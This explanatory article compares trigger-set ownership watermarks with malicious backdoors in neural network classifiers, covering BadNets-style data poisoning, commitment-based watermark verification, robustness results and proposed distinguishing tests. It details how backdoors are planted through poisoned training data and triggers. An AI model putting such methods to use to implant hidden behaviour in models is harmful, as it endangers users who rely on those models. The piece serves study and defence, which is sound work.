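# Trigger-set watermarks and backdoors in neural networks: can they be told apart?

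## What is a backdoor, and what is a trigger-set watermark?

A trigger-set watermark is a mark of ownership that the maker of a neural network trains into it. The maker picks a small set of inputs, gives each a deliberately wrong label, and trains the network to return those labels while still doing its normal task. Other users see normal behaviour. The maker keeps the set secret and can later run the same inputs through a suspected copy to count how many of the wrong labels it returns.

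The technique comes from computer security, where researchers had already shown that an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in a network in much the same way. They call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Here, a backdoor means any trained behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it, whatever their motive. A backdoor planted to harm or deceive the model's users is a malicious implant. A trigger is an input that activates a backdoor, or a pattern that does so when added to an input.

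### Classifiers, labels and access

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the highest-scoring one. The scores depend on the network's weights, a large collection of numbers set during training.

A training set is a collection of inputs paired with labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives the standard account of training. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label on each training example, and the training procedure looks for weights that minimise the sum of these losses. The trainer then runs the network on separate test inputs and computes its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary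 test inputs, without triggers, is called the clean accuracy. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

The procedure does not check whether a label is true, so a wrong label enters the sum exactly as a right one does, and the network can usually learn it. Boenisch (2020) explains in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* that many networks have more parameters than their task requires, and that this surplus makes backdoors possible.

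How much an outsider can learn about a finished network depends on their access. White-box access lets them read the weights, while black-box access only lets them send inputs through an interface and see the outputs. The distinction matters as much to an owner looking for stolen copies as to a buyer worried about what is inside a model.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who outsources the training of a neural network to another firm because training is expensive. The user specifies the network's design, holds back some labelled pictures, and accepts the finished network if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer can set the weights however it likes, as long as the network passes that check.

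They used data poisoning, which means adding examples chosen by the attacker to the training set. Their dataset had 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on stop signs in the training pictures, changed the labels of these pictures to "speed limit", and trained the network on them along with the untouched pictures. To keep the loss low, the network had to classify plain stop signs correctly and those with the yellow square as speed limits.

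The network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network the same group trained without a backdoor. With a small picture of a bomb instead of the square, the share of mislabelled stop signs was 94.2%, and with a flower it was 93.7%. The group also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

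The user's check misses the backdoor because the held-back pictures carry no stickers. A user who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious, because with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% in a network trained without the backdoor. But a user who has outsourced the training does not normally have such a network for comparison.

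The yellow square is a pattern trigger, a fixed patch, text or noise that changes the output on nearly any input that carries it. This attack used only stop signs as inputs, but other attacks target inputs from every class. Researchers usually measure such a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

A trigger can also be one particular input. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on face recognition whose trigger was a single instance. Five poisoned samples among 600,000 training images were enough to plant the backdoor, whereas the attackers needed about fifty when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. The extreme case is the isolated trigger, a single memorised input whose assigned label does not carry over to other inputs.

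Backdoors can also survive changes to the network. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers to classify Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. Adding the trigger sticker lowered the new network's accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. When the original American network had no backdoor, the sticker lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. This persistence is bad for the user, but very useful to somebody who wants to recognise a network after a thief has altered it.

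### The owner's problem

A neural network is expensive to train but easy to copy. A customer may pass it on in breach of the licence, or an employee may leak it. The owner then wants to show that someone else's network is a copy.

The earliest proposal, *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), put the mark in the weights. It added a term to the training loss that pushes the weights of one layer into a secret statistical pattern. To read a bit of the mark, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged weights by a row of secret coefficients and adds up the products; a sum of zero or more stands for 1, and a negative sum for 0. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 256-bit mark in one layer had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. Reading the mark requires white-box access to the model's weights.

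In *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) considered a leaked model running behind an online service, where an owner who suspects theft can only send queries. The watermark therefore has to be detectable from the model's answers. The owner needs inputs on which an independently trained network would probably answer differently. Ordinary pictures don't work because any good classifier labels them correctly, so correct labels don't show whose model it is.

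Le Merrer and colleagues found such inputs near the boundary between two classes. They altered pictures of handwritten digits very slightly, so that some fooled the network, and then trained the network to label all of them correctly. Their statistical test assumes that an unmarked network would match each recorded answer with probability one half. With 100 queries, fewer than 42 mismatches count as detection at the 5% level. The recorded answers are all correct, so a mark that an owner can check by query does not have to be a backdoor.

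They had considered training in wrong answers on arbitrary inputs, but rejected the idea because they expected it to damage the network's ordinary performance. Experiments in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) suggest that such training does little damage, at least for the classifiers tested. Adi and colleagues gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label from the classifier's list, such as "automobile", and trained the network on these pictures along with its normal data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it was 73.67% with the watermark and 74.01% without it.

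Such a secret list of inputs with assigned labels is called a trigger set, and the fraction of these inputs to which a network gives the assigned label is its trigger-set accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 network had a trigger-set accuracy of 100%, and the unmarked one had 7%. An abstract picture is an out-of-distribution input for a classifier of animals and vehicles, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's task. It has no correct label, and there is no particular reason for an unmarked network to return the label the owner chose.

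A group at IBM had much the same idea and presented its scheme at a security conference in 2018, according to VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the group, Zhang and colleagues, tried three kinds of trigger: training pictures with meaningful content added, pictures with noise added, and pictures unrelated to the task.

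Most black-box watermarking methods rely on backdoors, according to *WGLE* (2025), which proposes an alternative for networks that process graphs. *Cert-LAS* (2026) calls backdoor-based watermarking with synthetic triggers the dominant method for text-to-image models.

Several related techniques are also called watermarks or fingerprints. Some watermarks are placed in the pictures or text that a model generates, to help a reader establish where they came from. A trigger-set watermark is instead part of the model, and ordinary outputs need not carry any trace of it. The word "fingerprint" is used less consistently. Boenisch reserves it for traits that a model already has, without any extra training. In work on language models, it often means a secret prompt and a fixed reply that the owner trains into the model, which is the meaning used here.

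In the cases above, the thief copies a model by taking its weights, perhaps altering them afterwards. A thief can also copy a model without its weights, by querying it many times and training a new model on the answers. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own. Boenisch notes that a watermark does not necessarily pass in full to a model built from queries, so a missing watermark would not rule out this kind of copying.

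### A definition without a motive

Adi and colleagues also defined backdoors formally, in a way meant to cover attacks like BadNets as well as their own scheme. The definition starts from a ground-truth function f, which gives an input the label a human would give it. Some inputs, such as the abstract pictures, have no true label under f. D̄ is the set of inputs that do.

A backdoor is a pair (T, T_L). T is a set of inputs, the trigger set. T_L is a function that assigns to each input x in T a label other than f(x). If x has no true label, any label on the list counts as wrong. A model M is backdoored, for some small tolerance ε, when two conditions hold:

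Pr[ M(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε for x drawn from D̄ outside T

Pr[ M(x) ≠ T_L(x) ] ≤ ε for x drawn from T

The model misclassifies an ordinary input with probability at most ε, and its output on a trigger input differs from the planted label with probability at most ε. The first condition excludes inaccurate networks, and the second excludes accurate networks that have no planted behavior.

The published percentages can stand in for these probabilities. The marked CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.19% of clean test pictures and never departs from its planted labels, so it meets the definition with ε at about 0.062. The unmarked network departs from those labels 93% of the time, so it falls far short of the definition. Now let T be pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, and let T_L assign "speed limit" to each. The road-sign network misclassifies 10.7% of clean pictures and departs from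 the planted label on 9.7% of triggered ones, so it meets the same definition with ε at about 0.107. The first backdoor helps a vendor recognise a stolen model and the second could make a car drive through a junction without stopping, but under the definition they differ only in the size of ε, which here mostly reflects how hard the two tasks are.

This definition does not mention intent. Some others do, such as that of Li and colleagues, who define a backdoor attack as the injection of "hidden malicious behaviors". Their equation requires that the planted model agree with a clean one on every untriggered input and return a chosen result R on every triggered one. "Malicious" is their description of R, and removing the word would not change the equation. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses this neutrality to build an attack and a watermark from nearly the same construction.

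If a company downloads a model and finds that it gives certain pictures bizarre labels, that behaviour alone shows only that somebody may have trained it in. The form of the triggers might help the company work out who did so and why. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020) observes that attackers commonly overlay part of an image and seldom use the unrelated or abstract pictures found in some watermarks. Knowledge of the secret might also help. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the owner's claim rests on the assumption that only the model's provider knows the backdoor, but an attacker also knows his own backdoor.

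## How is a trigger-set watermark embedded and checked?

Anyone with access to a network can find a hundred inputs that it gets wrong and claim to have planted those errors. A list of wrong answers therefore supports an ownership claim only if its holder can show that the list existed before they could search the network. Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the list in advance, which fixes its contents without revealing them.

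### Commitments

A commitment scheme has two procedures. Com(x, r) takes a secret x and a random string r and returns a string c, which the owner publishes. Open(c, x, r) returns 1 if x and r are the values used to produce c, and 0 otherwise. The scheme is hiding if nobody can learn x from c, and binding if the owner cannot open c with a different x.

Adi and colleagues suggest building the commitments from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. In a simplified version, the owner hashes each secret together with the random string r. This string matters most for the labels, because a CIFAR-10 label is one of only ten words. Without r, anybody could hash all ten and see which result matched the commitment.

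### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

The watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms. KeyGen draws n triggers and gives each a wrong label. It then makes two commitments per trigger, one to the input and one to the label, each with a fresh random string. The triggers, labels and random strings form the marking key, which the owner keeps secret. The 2n commitments form the verification key, which the owner must publish before any check takes place, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. Otherwise the owner could examine somebody else's model first and make a key to fit it.

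The Mark algorithm trains the model to output the assigned label for each trigger. The owner can train a new network on the triggers and the ordinary data, or continue training a finished network with the triggers added. This step is the same as planting a backdoor and does not use the commitments.

Verify takes both keys and a suspected model. It checks that every label in the marking key is wrong, which stops a claimant from sealing ordinary pictures with their correct labels. It also checks that every commitment opens, so the claimant cannot swap in a different list. Finally, it runs the triggers through the model and accepts the claim if at most ε|T| answers differ from the assigned labels, where |T| is the number of triggers and ε is a small tolerance. With 100 triggers and ε = 0.1, the model has to reproduce at least 90 labels.

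Only the last check involves the model, and black-box access is enough. The result is yes or no. Boenisch calls such marks zero-bit because they carry no information beyond their own presence. An owner who sells the same marked model to twenty customers can recognise a leaked copy but cannot tell which customer leaked it. To identify the customer, the owner would need to use a different trigger set for each copy.

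Running Verify also reveals the triggers to whoever performs the check, and that person could then retrain the model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable when the checker is a judge or another trusted party. If people the owner does not trust will check the model repeatedly, the owner can train it on several trigger sets and reveal a new one each time, but too many sets will reduce the model's accuracy.

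They also sketch a version without this limit. It uses a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The protocol cannot show that the labels are wrong, because a human has to look at the pictures to judge that. The owner therefore commits to 4n triggers, and the checker tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the owner must open it. If the owner has included a correctly labelled picture, the checker catches it with probability one half, and n such pictures would all escape with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After this test, the checker can be confident that at least half of the unopened entries are real triggers, and the zero-knowledge argument then covers the unopened entries. Adi and colleagues left finding a practically efficient protocol of this kind as an open problem.

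### Four required properties

Verify should accept a model that the owner has honestly marked. Adi and colleagues also require four other properties. They define the last three as games that an attacker with limited computing time should have only a negligible chance of winning.

- Unchanged function: the marked model is about as accurate on ordinary inputs as the unmarked one.
- Non-trivial ownership: the attacker produces a pair of keys before seeing the model. The owner then trains and marks a model, and the attacker wins if Verify accepts the attacker's keys for it.
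- Unremovability: the attacker receives the marked model and the public verification key, and knows which algorithm the owner used. The attacker wins by producing a model of about the same accuracy that Verify rejects under the owner's keys.
- Unforgeability: the attacker again receives the marked model and the verification key, and wins by producing a marking key that passes Verify together with the owner's verification key.

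None of these games covers a thief who trains a second trigger set into the stolen copy and publishes commitments to it. Adi and colleagues call this ownership piracy and treat it separately from their theorem.

### The strong backdoor and the proof

A backdoor as defined earlier may lack these properties, since the definition allows backdoors that are easy to remove. The proof therefore starts from what Adi and colleagues call a strong backdoor, which must meet two further conditions. Two independently drawn trigger sets must almost never share an input, and the backdoor must be persistent.

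A backdoor is defined as persistent if any procedure that takes the marked model and returns an accurate model without the backdoor within time t would also return an accurate model within time t when given any other starting model. The starting model could be a network with random weights, so a thief who could remove the backdoor within time t could also train an accurate network from scratch in that time, and would have no reason to steal one.

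By the theorem, a strong backdoor and a commitment scheme together yield a watermark with all four properties. The unchanged-function property follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor, because the triggers are a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs.

The proof of non-trivial ownership uses the binding property of the commitments, which fixes the attacker's list before the model exists. If the list contains ordinary pictures, their labels have to be wrong, so an accurate model will label nearly all of them differently. If it contains pictures with no true label, the proof assumes that an unrelated model labels them at random. With ten classes, such a model assigns a different label to nine tenths of the pictures on average, far more than Verify allows. Unforgeability holds because the attacker would have to open the owner's commitments without knowing their contents.

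Adi and colleagues prove unremovability in two stages. First, they replace the commitments in the verification key, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because commitments are hiding, no single replacement noticeably changes the attacker's chance of success, so the attacker must do about as well with a key unrelated to the model. The attacker can therefore remove the backdoor using only the model. Second, persistence implies that this attacker could also turn any bad model into an accurate one just as quickly, which contradicts the proof's assumption that nobody can train an accurate model that fast.

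This argument combines standard cryptography with a nonstandard assumption that the backdoor is persistent, which is close to assuming that the mark cannot be removed. The theorem gives no reason to believe that the backdoor in any particular trained network is persistent, so persistence has to be tested. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) report attacks that defeated all 11 schemes they examined.

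### Training the mark in

In their experiments, Adi and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the 100 abstract pictures described earlier. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, a small group of examples. The researchers added two triggers to each CIFAR batch of 100 ordinary pictures.

One pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 takes 500 batches, so each trigger appears about ten times per pass. Over the full 60 passes, each trigger appears about 600 times, compared with 60 for an ordinary picture. Four or eight triggers per batch worked less well than two. The researchers suspected the network's normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data passing through them, and thought that the extra triggers slowed training.

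The table compares the earlier CIFAR figures with those for watermarks added after normal training and for ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Trigger-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after normal training | 93.65% | 100% |
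| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after normal training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy is 0.39 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the marked networks did slightly better than the unmarked one. The figures don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small may be chance. The two ways of embedding the mark appear to preserve clean accuracy equally well, although marks trained in from scratch survived later retraining better.

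### How likely is a false match?

An unmarked model that guesses among ten labels should match about 10 of 100 triggers, and the unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7. With a hundred labels, it should match about 1, and the unmarked CIFAR-100 network matched 1.

If each trigger has an independent one-in-ten chance of a match, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of reaching 90 or more is

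Pr[at least 90 matches] = Σ C(100, k) (1/10)ᵏ (9/10)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 90, …, 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 100. The sum is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, and nearly all of it comes from the term for exactly 90 matches.

The same reasoning shows how many triggers an owner needs. Adi and colleagues want the chance of a false match to be at most 2⁻ⁿ, where n is a security level that the owner chooses, and they print the condition

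|T| > n ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1)

where |L| is the number of labels. This must be a mistake. With ten labels and ε = 0.05 the denominator is −0.85, so a trigger set of any size would satisfy the condition.

The correct bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the tool they cite. For |T| independent trials, the inequality limits the chance that the observed share of successes exceeds the expected share by d or more to at most exp(−2|T|d²). A guessing model matches an expected share of 1/|L|, and Verify demands a share of 1 − ε, so d = 1 − ε − 1/|L|. Requiring exp(−2|T|d²) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and solving for |T| gives

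|T| ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

For n = 128, a common security level in cryptography, with ε = 0.05 and ten labels, the right-hand side is 88.7 / 1.445, or about 61.4, so 62 triggers are enough. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and calculating the binomial sum exactly lowers the number to 44.

These calculations treat the model's answers as independent, which they may well not be. For example, an unmarked network might label almost every abstract picture a frog. The calculations still hold if the owner drew each label at random and without reference to the network, because each label then has a one-in-ten chance of matching the network's answer, regardless of whether the other labels match.

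An owner who gives every trigger the same label loses this protection. If the label is "frog", the network just described matches nearly all hundred triggers by accident, so the chance of a false match depends on how often unmarked networks also label the triggers "frog". The calculation also doesn't cover a claimant who deliberately alters inputs so that many networks misclassify them in the same way, a problem that arises in ownership disputes.

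A larger trigger set gives stronger evidence but is harder to train into the model. According to *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2024), the set must be small enough not to reduce the model's accuracy noticeably and large enough for the match to be statistically significant. Good triggers can also run out. *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (2024) proposes using pictures that show several features at once, which are rare in ordinary datasets. On CIFAR-10, 75 triggers in a set of 100 received their assigned labels, but only 88 in a set of 200 did. Both results are far above the 10% expected from guessing, but neither would meet a 90% threshold.

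### Other kinds of trigger

The 11 schemes that Lee and colleagues tested follow the same basic procedure and differ mainly in the choice of images and labels.

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues at IBM (2018) used three kinds of trigger. They added content such as a company's name to images, added noise in a set pattern, or used unrelated pictures, which work much like the abstract ones.

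Added text and added noise are pattern triggers, so the owner doesn't need a stored list and can put the pattern on a new picture at the time of the check. The group's patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), also describes a paired query, in which the owner submits one picture with the pattern and one without. A copy of the marked model should return the preset label for the first and the true label for the second. An unmarked classifier would most likely ignore the company's name and return the true label both times, so an accidental match should be rarer than one in ten.

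This flexibility makes the secret easier to guess, because someone who sees a single picture with the company's name on it can work out the rest of the mark. Revealing some of the abstract pictures and their labels gives away nothing about the others, since they are unrelated to one another. Pattern triggers that share one preset label also provide weaker statistical evidence than the same number of unrelated triggers would. If some feature of the pattern happens to push an unmarked network towards that label, it will do so in every query.

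### Later designs

Much of the later work tries to make watermarks carry over to a surrogate, a network that a thief trains on the original's outputs. The thief sends ordinary pictures, and the outputs for these may reveal nothing about how the original handles abstract trigger images. *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) traces the problem to triggers that have nothing in common with ordinary data. The network learns these triggers separately, so an attacker can erase them without harming its normal performance. The paper's remedy is to use triggers that overlap with ordinary data to a suitable degree.

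*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) creates this overlap inside the network. Each input produces a list of numbers in the network's inner layers, called its representation, and the design uses a quantity known as the soft nearest neighbour loss to measure how well the representations of triggers and ordinary pictures mix. For a representation xᵢ it is

−log( Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/τ) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/τ) )

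averaged over all the representations. The upper sum runs over the other members of the same group, either triggers or ordinary pictures, and the lower sum runs over all other inputs. The symbol ‖ ‖ stands for distance, and τ is a constant that determines how quickly the influence of distant points fades.

Suppose a trigger has only two neighbours, another trigger and an ordinary picture. If the ordinary picture is far away, the two sums are almost equal and the loss is close to 0. If both neighbours are equally near, the ratio of the sums is one half and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. A high loss means the groups are mixed. The owner trains the network to keep this loss high while still giving the right answers for the task and the assigned labels for the triggers. The same neurons then handle both the task and the watermark. A thief who copies the network's ordinary behaviour is therefore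 more likely to copy the watermark too, and one who tries to remove the watermark risks damaging the network's performance on the task.

Margin-based designs train the original network so that each trigger lies well inside the region of its assigned label, away from the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the network's answer changes from one label to another. A surrogate's boundary never matches the original's exactly. Triggers often fail to carry over because they lie closer to the surrogate's boundary than other members of their assigned class, according to 2023 work by Kim and colleagues cited in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*. When a trigger lies well inside its region, a small shift of the boundary leaves the answer unchanged.

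The third approach aims for a mathematical guarantee against changes to the weights. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses the typical trigger-set accuracy among many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. If a thief moves the original weights a short distance, the new noisy copies overlap heavily with the old ones, so the typical accuracy can fall only by a limited amount. The guarantee holds up to a stated distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. A larger change may or may not destroy the mark.

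Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, review these designs and several newer ones. One newer design gives a trigger no fixed wrong label, which makes the marked model's answers harder for an attacker to exploit. Another places a separate private model inside the one it protects and leaves the original weights unchanged. A later certified scheme extends the guarantee to other ways of measuring the change in weights. Ngo and colleagues say that most schemes still have little theory behind their claims of robustness. They also describe a trade-off between how well a mark survives, how much information it carries and how little it disturbs the model's normal task.

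## Where do a watermark and a malicious implant coincide, and where do they differ?

The trigger set of Adi and colleagues is a list of abstract pictures, and the road-sign attack of Gu and colleagues uses a yellow sticker. They look different but meet the same formal definition. Researchers have pointed to several features that might separate watermarks from malicious implants in general. These features describe typical cases fairly well, but all have exceptions.

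### What the two have in common

Owners and attackers plant their triggers by the same training procedure, and the description of it in *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) fits both. Some watermarking schemes directly use an attack method. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025), for example, marks image classifiers with the BadNets attack, using ten rectangular noise patches in fixed positions.

Researchers also measure watermarks and malicious backdoors in the same way. *ComMark* (2025), a watermarking scheme for black-box checks, reports the share of watermark samples that the model assigns to a target label, which backdoor research calls the attack success rate.

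Both parties also need to keep their triggers secret, because a user who knew the attacker's trigger could block it, and a thief who knew the owner's triggers could train the planted answers away. Both want clean accuracy to stay the same, because otherwise the user would reject the model or the customer would not pay for it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* concludes that accuracy on held-back test inputs cannot reveal a backdoor, and the same is true of a watermark.

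A watermark's owner and an attacker who plants a backdoor both want the behaviour to survive later training. Guo, Tondi and Barni connect the effort to make watermarks robust with the effort to make backdoors robust, so a method that helps an owner may well help an attacker.

*Neural Network Laundering* distinguishes backdoors from watermarks by who uses them: adversaries use backdoors, while owners use watermarks against adversaries. A defender examining a model cannot observe this difference in purpose and has to rely on features of the triggers and their labels.

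### Five proposed differences

Pattern triggers, such as a sticker, are common in both watermarks and malicious implants. The IBM group's watermarks use them, and so does *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*. An abstract picture is instead an isolated trigger.

Watermarks and malicious implants also usually differ in the labels they assign. Adi and colleagues drew a random label for each picture in their watermark. Nearly all attacks give every poisoned example the same label, as *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) notes, which lets the attacker predict the model's mistake. But the IBM group's watermark also used a single label. *Neural Network Laundering* reproduced that scheme with the label "0" for every marked digit and "airplane" for every marked CIFAR-10 picture. Some attacks also use more than one label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists variants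 with several triggers, each with its own label.

Out-of-distribution trigger inputs look like a better sign of a watermark, because attackers have little use for them. An attacker usually wants to change an answer that somebody relies on.

Owners, however, sometimes have good reason to choose ordinary inputs as triggers. A thief who runs a stolen model as an online service can screen incoming queries and withhold the model's real answer from any that look odd. Li, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, therefore take their triggers from the training data. The owner hashes each chosen picture into a short code, then assigns the picture a label that depends on that code, the owner's identity key and the codes of the pictures before it. A photograph of a dog may be labelled "ship". With 100 such triggers, the CIFAR-10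 classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.49%, about the same as with four more conventional designs (92.40% to 92.47%).

The number of triggers doesn't reliably distinguish a watermark from a malicious implant either. Adi and colleagues used a hundred pictures for their watermark, but an owner can use a single pattern, just as an attacker can.

Li, Wang and Zhu argue that a watermark has to identify its owner in a way that outsiders cannot easily forge, while attack designers do not care how hard their triggers are to generate. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* encodes an identity in ten patches, each standing for one bit. The 1,024 possible combinations are enough to give many customers distinguishable copies.

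But attackers can also tie a backdoor to an identity. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* presents an attack on image classifiers based on a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. An attacker may want this so that nobody else can use the backdoor. An owner's identity can also be hidden, because labels computed with a hash function look random to anyone without the key. A defender who recovered all of the owner's triggers might still see no sign of an owner.

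### The comparison by Li, Wang and Zhu

Li, Wang and Zhu distinguish attacks from watermarks on three points. In their account, an attack's trigger is arbitrary and carries no identity information, while a watermark's triggers encode several bits of identity. An attack needs only one trigger, while a watermark needs one or more. The attacker faces a defender who has the weights and retrains them, while the watermark's owner faces a thief who filters queries without changing the weights.

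The two descriptions overlap on the number of triggers, since "one or more" includes one. The requirement to encode identity describes what a watermark ought to have. Li, Wang and Zhu themselves describe early watermarks as zero-bit and hold that such marks cannot serve as legal evidence. Adi and colleagues' scheme encodes no identity in the triggers but ties them to the owner through published commitments. Those commitments lie outside the model, so their absence from the weights does not indicate who planted the triggers.

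Even the third point, which describes the opponent's situation, does not cleanly separate watermarks from implants. A thief with a copy of the weights can retrain them, which is the threat in Adi and colleagues' unremovability game, and a user worried about an implant can also filter inputs. The comparison helps watermark designers because it lists demands that attackers rarely face, but it cannot show whether a trigger found in a model is a watermark or an implant.

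### What the holder of a trigger can change

A more useful comparison is what a person can do with the secret. Suppose one vendor has trained a road-sign classifier to give each of 100 abstract pictures a randomly chosen label, and another vendor has trained one to classify any sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit".

Someone who holds the 100 abstract pictures can make the classifier label one of them a stop sign and another a warning sign. None of the pictures shows a road sign, so none has a correct label, and the classifier still gives every real sign its usual label.

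Someone with the backdoor's sticker can put it on any sign, including one erected after training ended. If the sticker works as often as it did on stop signs in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, about 903 of every 1,000 signs that would otherwise get another label will get the backdoor's target label. Someone with the watermark's abstract pictures can't use them to change the label of a new sign.

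This contrast suggests a measurement, the transfer test. The tester takes a known trigger t and 1,000 ordinary inputs, and runs each input through the model M with and without the trigger. Writing x + t for an input x with the trigger added, the score is

T(t) = max over labels y of #{x : M(x) ≠ y and M(x + t) = y} / 1,000

where # stands for the number of inputs. In words, the tester counts how many answers change to each label and takes the largest count. A sticker that moves 903 inputs to "speed limit" scores 0.903. An isolated trigger should score close to zero.

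The tester must add the trigger so that the original input stays recognisable. An abstract picture normally fills the whole frame, so the tester would have to shrink it into a corner or blend it in faintly. If it hid the input completely, the tester would only be showing the model the memorised picture again.

The score also needs a baseline, because any sticker can hide part of a sign. In the Swedish experiment by Gu and colleagues, the sticker lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points even in a network that had never contained the backdoor. Testing a random patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the effect comes from covering the sign.

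Running the test on an independently trained model also guards against mistaking a universal adversarial patch for a planted trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes these patches, which it calls "ghost" backdoors, as patterns computed from a finished model that fool it on many inputs although nobody trained them in. They usually work less often than planted triggers, and their form depends on the model, whereas whoever plants a backdoor can choose any pattern. A high score is therefore easier to interpret when the tester got the trigger from someone who already knew it than when the tester found it by searching the model.

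### Why no feature settles the question

The transfer test measures how widely a trigger works, not the intent of whoever planted it. The IBM group's watermark with a company's name should score high, because the owner needs it to work on fresh pictures. A defender who treated every high score as proof of an attack would wrongly accuse that owner.

A low score does not rule out an attack either. The face-recognition attack described earlier used a single instance as its trigger. An attacker who wants to enter one building as a particular employee needs only one wrong answer from the model, so the trigger could score near zero and still work. An attacker could also plant a harmless trigger set of abstract pictures alongside a harmful sticker trigger, so recognising an owner's typical trigger set does not show that the rest of the model is safe.

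Backdoors can also have other innocent origins. Guo, Tondi and Barni describe trapdoor honeypots, which are backdoors that a defender plants to catch people who craft deceptive inputs. Someone searching for a small input change that fools the network is likely to find and use the planted weakness, and the defender can then recognise the attempt. Such a trigger is neither an ownership mark nor a malicious implant, although the defender designs it to cause misclassification.

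### Dataset watermarks

If form cannot distinguish a watermark from a malicious implant, the amount of harm each causes might. Dataset watermarks are a difficult case for this criterion because even an honest owner exposes other people to risk.

Many published datasets are licensed for research and teaching but not for commercial use. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed that the publisher poison a small share of the data before releasing it. Models trained on the data then have a backdoor, and the publisher can query a commercial product to see whether it responds to the trigger. The paper used the BadNets patch and a fainter pattern blended into the picture as triggers.

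A publisher who watermarks a dataset with backdoor examples is in the same position as an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to somebody else's training set. The trainer has not agreed to the backdoor and may not know about it. The backdoor also affects people who respect the licence, such as a university laboratory using the dataset for permitted research.

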